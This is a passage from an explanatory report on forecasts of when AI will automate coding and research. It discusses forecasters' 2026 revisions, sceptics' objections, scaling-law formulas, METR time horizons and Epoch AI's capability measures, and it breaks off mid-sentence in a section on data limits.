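| Turn of 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 | A new model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue |
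| 10 November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The model released in December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project said much of the difference arose because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the period before coding was fully automated.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in the spring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mainly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR had improved its test and added new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

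Kokotajlo also changed his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this change brings the automated coder forward by about six months. So about a third of his total shift of roughly a year and a half came from his judgement of one model, which may be sound, rather than from a measurement. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also gave the group a rough check against its own scenario. It found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the automated coder in 2028.

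By August the group had grown uneasy about relying on time horizons, since nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a programming staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One used AI companies' revenue. The other, their favourite, used "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. If the uplift today is $U_0$, the doubling time is $d$ and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of $U_{AC}$, the wait is

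$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall forecast was half a year earlier.

The formula is easy to use, but the present uplift is hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought its figures too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a date in the autumn of 2027 and an uplift of 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. The group was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave similar dates, but its members still disagreed a good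 deal about how late an automated coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, their co-author Brendan Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070.

METR then reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI. According to Lifland and colleagues, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up this large by November 2026. The group's December forecasts had moved later because they assumed that AI would not help AI research much until it could do all the coding. METR's estimate contradicted that assumption.

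Lifland's forecast moved much earlier in under three months. In August he saw a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. In November he thought an SAR likely by the end of 2027. An SAR has to do all of a company's coding and research, so it cannot come before an automated coder, and his November forecast implies that an automated coder is also likely by the end of 2027.

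Critics could say, with some justification, that four revisions in a year suggest the model follows the news, although leaving the forecast unchanged after METR's report would have been harder to defend. The more serious worry is that much of the November change rests on an estimate for a single company, which METR gave as anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The group published in a hurry, said that its modelling might contain errors, and could not establish why its earlier model had been wrong. These are reasons to expect a fifth revision, which could go in either direction.

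### Who else moved in November

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led work on AI safety at OpenAI and then for the US government. On 16 November he told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development continued without slowing. He described systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Superintelligence in this sense is a harder milestone than an SAR or TED-AI, so his estimate is compatible with the 35–65% that the AI Futures Project gives for TED-AI before 2028, on a similar condition.

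In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano cited METR's finding and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced within about a month as reasons his view had changed.

Patel also changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. He recalls that models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and that two years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, because researchers can test whether a new method makes training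 more efficient.

Patel defines the outcome as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. In this report's terms that is TED-AI, so his date is for something short of what Christiano described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that current AIs are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 cannot do his video editor's job. He expects narrow skill at AI research to produce the general ability they lack. If it doesn't, most of his reason for the new date no longer holds.

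The same week, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, said that he too was moving his forecast earlier. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) writes that "monumentally transformative things may well happen within months rather than years", and cites Christiano's interview as a further reason to think so.

Mowshowitz had less sympathy for people who suddenly changed their forecasts. He thought their new dates were a move in the right direction, but that they should have changed them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. He also thought some had now gone too far by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He still put the chance of an SAR that year at a little under half. If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to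 one by the end of 2028.

### The sceptics

People who reject early dates dispute different steps of the argument, and some would not accept that there is a date to forecast.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and one of the sceptics, wrote in September that AI would not "launch" in the next six months (*AI will not "launch" again*, Bryson 2026). She thinks the real dangers in that period are elections, wars, inequality and the climate. She also says one could say that superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing, because writing lets a society think better than any of its members. Her definition makes the forecasts above look confused but doesn't contradict them, because a company could build a machine that outperforms every expert whether or not human civilisation already counts as superintelligent.

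Three well-known critics deny that scaling up current methods will be enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that systems trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the physical world. François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of reasoning tests, objects to how people measure progress. In his view, intelligence is the ability to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, so a system can gain many skills through vast training without becoming much more intelligent.

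Marcus's claim that AI progress has hit a wall is hard to reconcile with the past year, in which a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is weaker evidence against LeCun and Chollet. A company can train a model on millions of problems whose solutions a computer can check, and this doesn't require the model to handle a cluttered kitchen or pick up a new job in a week. Patel concedes part of their case in his remark about his video editor. LeCun and Chollet would still have to explain why AI research needs the abilities they say are missing, since it happens on computers and companies can partly check its results.

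A third group agrees about where AI is heading but disputes how fast it will get there. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), published in September, the futurist Ramez Naam, who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power, responds sceptically to the belief that self-improving AI will take off suddenly. The philosopher Dan Williams sets out the group's general position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). He separates three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He finds it more plausible that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual.

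Williams is sceptical partly because the early forecasts predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Events of that kind almost never happen, so he starts out doubtful and wants unusually strong evidence. This is a fair demand, but it applies most strongly to the third claim, because an AI that does AI research better than people do would not yet have transformed anything on the day its training finished. He acknowledges that he knows of no decisive argument for scepticism and that sceptics must allow that the early forecasts may be right.

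Ege Erdil, a sceptic of this sort, debated Kokotajlo on 27 November about the chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either figure should alarm governments. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

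### What insiders know and what they gain

Company staff see new models first, and they also know how much of their own work AI has taken over. Patel gives two examples that the companies have since published. Anthropic says that by August 2026 Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. An outsider who relied on released products would have learned of either change late.

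Company leaders also gain from being believed, because a company that seems two years from superintelligence can raise money on better terms and recruit people who want to be there when it happens. 80,000 Hours concludes that these leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but have also been too optimistic. It expects progress to be slower than they say, perhaps by only a few years.

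One test of the leaders' sincerity is whether they act on their forecasts. Patel asked Amodei in February why Anthropic was not spending far more on computing power if a country of geniuses was so close. Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2026), that he was confident about the technology but unsure how many years would pass before "the trillions in revenue start rolling in". Other large companies were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. His answer is consistent with his forecast, and it implies a delay between the technology's arrival and its economic effects, much like the one Williams expects.

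Nobody can infer Amodei's motive from his calls to slow down alone, because a warning that AI is about to become dangerously powerful is also a claim that it is about to become powerful. Nor do limits on a company's own product necessarily hurt its share price. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before it lets a new frontier model work on the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Its shares, which had slipped below their $83 offer price the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the news, though investors may have had other reasons to buy.

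Better evidence comes from people who hold similar views without the same financial interest. The AI Futures Project sells no models, and in December 2025 it moved its dates later, even though *AI 2027* had made it well known. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen, and he urged AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Financial interest also doesn't reliably predict who gives earlier dates. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, yet he gives later dates than the forecasters who have nothing to sell.

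Some outside forecasters have gone from expecting later dates than OpenAI to expecting earlier ones. When OpenAI announced its target of an automated researcher by March 2028, Kokotajlo was about to publish a median forecast of late 2029 for the automated coder alone. A year later, he and his colleagues expected something more demanding than OpenAI's automated researcher before March 2028. Self-interest at the companies cannot explain an outside forecast that is earlier than the company's own.

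But the outsiders' agreement is less convincing than their number suggests, because they draw on much of the same evidence. Kokotajlo's uplift estimates relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. METR's researchers spent three months inside Anthropic, which makes their assessment the nearest thing to an independent audit, and the AI Futures Project, Christiano and Patel all cite it. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay. Häggström cites Christiano. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, most of these forecasts will have to move later together. The mathematical results are separate evidence, since anyone with a proof checker can confirm them, but they only show what AI can do in mathematics, and the sceptics dispute the step from there to AI research.

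## Scaling laws, and the different beliefs people hold about them

Dario Amodei expects superintelligence much earlier than Ege Erdil does, though both have worked on scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate a model's error to its size and to the computing power and data used to train it. Amodei co-wrote an early and influential paper on them, and Erdil helped correct the constants in the best-known later paper. People who agree on the formulas can still give very different dates, because "believing in scaling laws" can mean at least four things, and the formulas directly support only one of them.

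### What the formulas measure

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

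Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When they spent each budget of computing power $C$ in the best way they could find, the loss followed a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C_c$ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) times the computing power. These are poor returns by most standards, but the relation held over eight orders of magnitude, and the model's shape (many thin layers or a few wide ones) hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, though they noted that it "must flatten out eventually".

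They also advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made the short runs look worse than they needed to. After training more than 400 models with schedules that matched the length of each run, the DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. It fitted the loss with a formula that treats the two separately:

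$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since the next word can't always be known. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is for limited training text. $A$ and $B$ set how large these penalties are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. To test the result, the team trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about as much computing power to train but had four times as many parameters and much less data.

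The advice held up better than the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the printed formula did not fit them. The printed exponents had lost too many digits to rounding. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have added them up, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of

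$$1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974$$

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so ten times as much compute allows both $N$ and $D$ to grow by a factor of 3.16. The two penalties then shrink to 0.055 and 0.049. The loss falls by less than 3%, to 1.921, but the part of it that training can remove falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104.

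The correction also raised $E$, the estimated minimum loss. The original constants put $E$ at 1.69, about 0.25 below Chinchilla's loss, and the corrected formula leaves noticeably less loss to remove. Models may still have just as much ability to gain, because the last few hundredths of the loss could include the hardest predictions, such as the next line of a correct proof.

Both teams ended up recommending about 20 training tokens per parameter. Companies often deliberately use far more. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, and that a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run.

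For years nobody could derive the exponents from anything more basic, so extrapolating meant trusting that a line would stay straight. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gave the first theory that predicts the exponents for language models limited mainly by data. The theory uses two properties of the text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much additional context helps predict the next token. Its predictions matched training runs on two small collections of text. This is a reason to think the laws reflect something about language itself, but the runs were far smaller than those for frontier models.

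### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from two methods that these formulas leave out. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The other is letting a trained model work through a problem at length before it answers.

For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fits better than a power law. If $R_0$ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, the share after spending computing power $C$ is

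$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power that yields half the possible gain, and $b$ sets how steep the curve is. With $b = 1$, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields 91% of the gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

Any score that stops at 100% has to level off somewhere, but this ceiling moved when the team changed the method. Using more precise arithmetic in one layer of the model raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model raised it further. A plateau may therefore reflect a flaw in the training method and be only weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

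The team also fitted its curve to the first 50,000 hours of chip time in a training run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000 hours, though one doubling is a much less demanding test than eight orders of magnitude. More laws of this kind have appeared since. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in computing power, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a law for how the initial training on text changes the later learning curve.

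Reinforcement learning also began as a small part of the computing power used in training. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used 3.75% as much computing power for it as for the initial training. A company that starts there can increase reinforcement learning tenfold and still use less than half as much computing power for it as for the initial training, but a second tenfold increase would require almost four times as much as the initial training.

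Getting better at the training problems does not reliably make a model better at other work. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The fitted curves also predicted later training better for some mixes of training problems and some test subjects than for others.

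The same experiments bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it already has. On several tests, mostly in mathematics, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt at each problem but worse with 1,024, as if training had made its answers more reliable but less varied. But on a type of puzzle that the Qwen model had almost never solved in a single attempt, training raised the share it could solve within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues explain both results by a shift in which strategies the model tends to use. After training, it used fewer strategies per question, but about 13% of its answers followed one that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model.

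*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes three forms of thinking time: a system can produce many answers and choose among them, revise one answer repeatedly, or let the model decide how long to reason. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model's success rate decays exponentially as problems get bigger, but that the size of problem it can handle grows as a power of its parameter count. Correct answers to bigger problems also take more tokens. A company pays for that thinking each time somebody asks a question, but pays for training only once.

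### Four beliefs

The most modest belief is that loss will keep falling along the curve. The evidence for this is strong, but the belief concerns only how well a model predicts text, so a person can hold it and still doubt that useful abilities will follow. Loss is an average over every token, and a model could lower it by getting better at guessing names and dates. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that while loss falls smoothly, performance on individual tasks may rise steadily, level off or get worse. Still, most of the 66 tasks they studied were predictable, though no single formula covered them all. Simple S-shaped curves predicted accuracy with an average error of 3.6%, and a neural network trained on data from earlier training runs cut the error to 2%.

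The scaling hypothesis is the claim that roughly current methods will be enough for general intelligence if they get enough computing power and data. People can expect useful abilities to keep growing without accepting this claim. In the median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, AI reliably succeeds at eight-hour software tasks at least two decades before AGI arrives. That gap would make sense if AGI also requires something that software tests do not measure, such as learning on the job, and achieving it takes a new idea. François Chollet holds roughly this view.

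The scaling hypothesis, in turn, gives no date. None of the formulas above contains time. To get from "enough computing power would do it" to a year, a person must also believe that computing power and algorithmic efficiency will keep growing fast. Forecasters usually combine the two into effective compute. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the efficiency gains from better algorithms:

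$$C_{\text{eff}} = C_{\text{train}} \times M$$

If a company uses four times as much computing power as last year, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

Two people can both accept the scaling hypothesis and think general intelligence needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, but disagree about how fast industry can supply it. One expects tenfold growth each year, which makes the wait four years. The other thinks that chip factories, power stations and investors' patience will hold growth to 50% a year, which makes the wait nearly 23 years. Conversely, an investor may reject the scaling hypothesis outright but be confident that computing power will grow quickly, because customers pay well for existing models.

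People arguing about when superintelligence will arrive often use evidence for one of these beliefs to support another. A new model whose loss exactly matches the prediction is no evidence that present methods can produce general intelligence. The formula used to predict loss may still be accurate when a model disappoints its users.

### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster cannot tell from a model's loss whether it could do a programmer's job, so the link between scaling and ability depends on other measurements. Most of the debate is about two of them.

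METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

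$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The agent has a 50% chance at $t = h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. The number $\beta$ (unrelated to the exponent in the Chinchilla formula) measures how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. Turning the equation round gives the horizon for any success rate $p$, in the form that METR (2026) uses:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. An agent that succeeded half the time on five-hour tasks would therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour.

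A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, rather than a colleague who knows the code.

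The method is weakest on very long tasks. They are expensive to set, few people finish them, and METR has often had to estimate how long they would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The original paper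 found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The long-run doubling time also stayed at 196 days when METR changed its task suite in January, although METR had to reuse old estimates for the earliest models (METR, 2026).

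A steady doubling of AI time horizons may not represent steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how hard 26 AI systems found them. Between two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the data about equally well. Their forecasts differ widely, which makes it hard to predict a date from the chart.

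The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, builds it from 41 benchmarks. Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before the best models score near the maximum, but many models have scores on several of them. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder, and these overlaps link old benchmarks to new ones. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 mini on its medium setting, at about 142, scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

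The index has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the distance between scores depends on the statistical model. This is a fair objection to treating ten points on the index as a fixed amount of ability, and a change in the index's growth rate is more convincing when other measures show it too.

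### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI looked for such a change in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML, a test in which models have to submit working code. For the mathematics index, the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly is

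$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

The team fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They scored each curve on later data not used in the fit, mainly from the following six months, then added another data point to the fit and repeated the test. This is a better check than comparing how well the curves fit the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly.

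Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines described all three best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. It also could not isolate the cause, because companies had increased both reinforcement learning and thinking time within the same few months.

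Anyone who had relied on the Chinchilla formula alone would probably have missed this speed-up, because it coincided with new ways of using computing power. It supports people who expected abilities to keep growing, but gives less support to those who expected that growth to follow from one smooth curve. If the pace depends on finding new methods, it could drop when the current ones stop producing gains.

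WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not been training for those conditions. A break would also be hard to detect because its record includes only about a year of models from before the change. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration in the ECI and the time horizon may reflect a shared distortion, because the people who design benchmarks respond to the models of the day. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with the data prepared in four different ways and reached the same conclusions, but that does not rule out a bias in the benchmarks themselves.

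Epoch AI's main reservation is that the three accelerating measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. METR's November update suggests that this reservation is justified. The update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Because the models had no successes, that task cannot yet show whether their judgement is improving slowly or quickly.

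## The argument from scaling to an early date, premise by premise

People who expect expert-level AI soon because of scaling usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. AI's abilities rise predictably with effective compute, which counts both computing power and better algorithms.
2. Effective compute will keep growing fast for some years.
3. The amount needed to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks lies within the range that this growth will cover.
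4. AI of that kind will therefore probably arrive within those years.

The conclusion describes TED-AI. Superintelligence would take either more growth or a push from AI that does AI research.

Mild doubts about the premises add up. Someone who gives each of the three an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it hold, should give all three together about a 51% chance. The other 49% includes cases where expert-level AI arrives later. If effective compute stops growing fast in 2029, for example, AI may still reach that level in 2035 or 2045.

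### Two versions of the argument

In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) saw reason to expect AI that could automate most cognitive work by 2040 or much sooner, if companies could keep scaling up language models and the models kept getting better and more general. Otherwise, the path to AGI looked far longer to him. He put 70% on reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware, and 30% on language models and anything like them being a dead end.

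He wrote most of the essay as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The believer points out that performance had improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of computing power, and that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less. The believer asks why the trend should stop just short of advanced reasoning. The sceptic replies that text is running out and that a new kind of network is unlikely to help in time, because the field took more than twenty years to get from LSTMs, an older design, to the transformers behind today's models, and would now need a bigger jump.

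Benjamin Todd makes the argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and he updated in October 2026. He attributes recent progress to four drivers: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, more thinking time per question, and "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and memory so it can work through long tasks as an agent. More computing power and more researchers help advance all four, and Todd expects all four to keep working until at least 2028.

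By his numbers, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective each year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. Five years at that rate multiplies it by 250,000. By around 2028, companies could train a model with about 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. The increase from GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4 was equally large.

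Todd also expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030, because researchers have found one every year or two and look for another when an old one fades. Reasoning models took off in 2024, just as many people were saying progress had stalled. The pattern is real, but it rests on a few cases, and nobody can extrapolate discoveries as confidently as chip prices.

### Whether ability rises predictably

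Loss falls predictably, but a forecaster has to predict what AI can do. Patel's sceptic complained that popular benchmarks mostly tested memory, with questions such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can complete changes to software projects, GPT-4 scored 1.7%. The complaint about memory is much weaker now that models have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, since they could not have memorised proofs that didn't exist. The doubts about long, complicated work have held up better.

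Abilities have also risen faster than predicted. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, models had saturated it by September 2026. A surprise in either direction counts against predictability, even though people who expect early dates tend to welcome surprises like this one. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that more effective compute reliably brings more ability, but the rate can change within a year and the next change could be a slowdown.

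A more serious objection is that the test tasks differ from real jobs. METR chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and describes them as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. In its original study, the AI agents it tested did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

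*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, roughly estimates the gap. Compared with METR's suite, the 50% time horizon seems to be about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work. A model with an even chance of completing ten-hour METR tasks would then have an even chance at 200-hour tasks that are easy to check, but only at three- to five-hour tasks from the companies' internal work.

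A lower starting point delays the date but does not necessarily refute the argument. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, each starting from a different level, and Redwood Research does not see the gap on company tasks growing quickly. If the horizon for some kind of messy work is 50 times shorter than for software but doubles just as fast, it is 5.6 doublings behind, or a little under two years at four months per doubling. If it doubles only half as fast, the lag grows every year.

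So the objection is strongest if ability at messy work grows more slowly, and there is some reason to think it does. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. 80,000 Hours argues that it also works elsewhere, given more time and computing power, because judging a business strategy is easier than devising one and AI can do the judging. OpenAI's o1 model got better at legal reasoning, apparently without explicit training in it. But models did badly on the judgement tasks that METR added in November. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on them, Newsroom America reports.

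Even a huge advantage on clean tasks may do little for a whole job. If a programmer spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

because deciding what to build and talking to colleagues take as long as before.

A small gain in reliability can suddenly make an agent useful. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time. So it is risky to infer from an agent's present failures that success is years away.

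### How long the inputs can keep growing

In 2023 the most worrying limit was data. Patel's sceptic put the training needed for a model to write a convincing scientific paper at $10^{35}$ operations. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and with $C = 6ND$, the data required is

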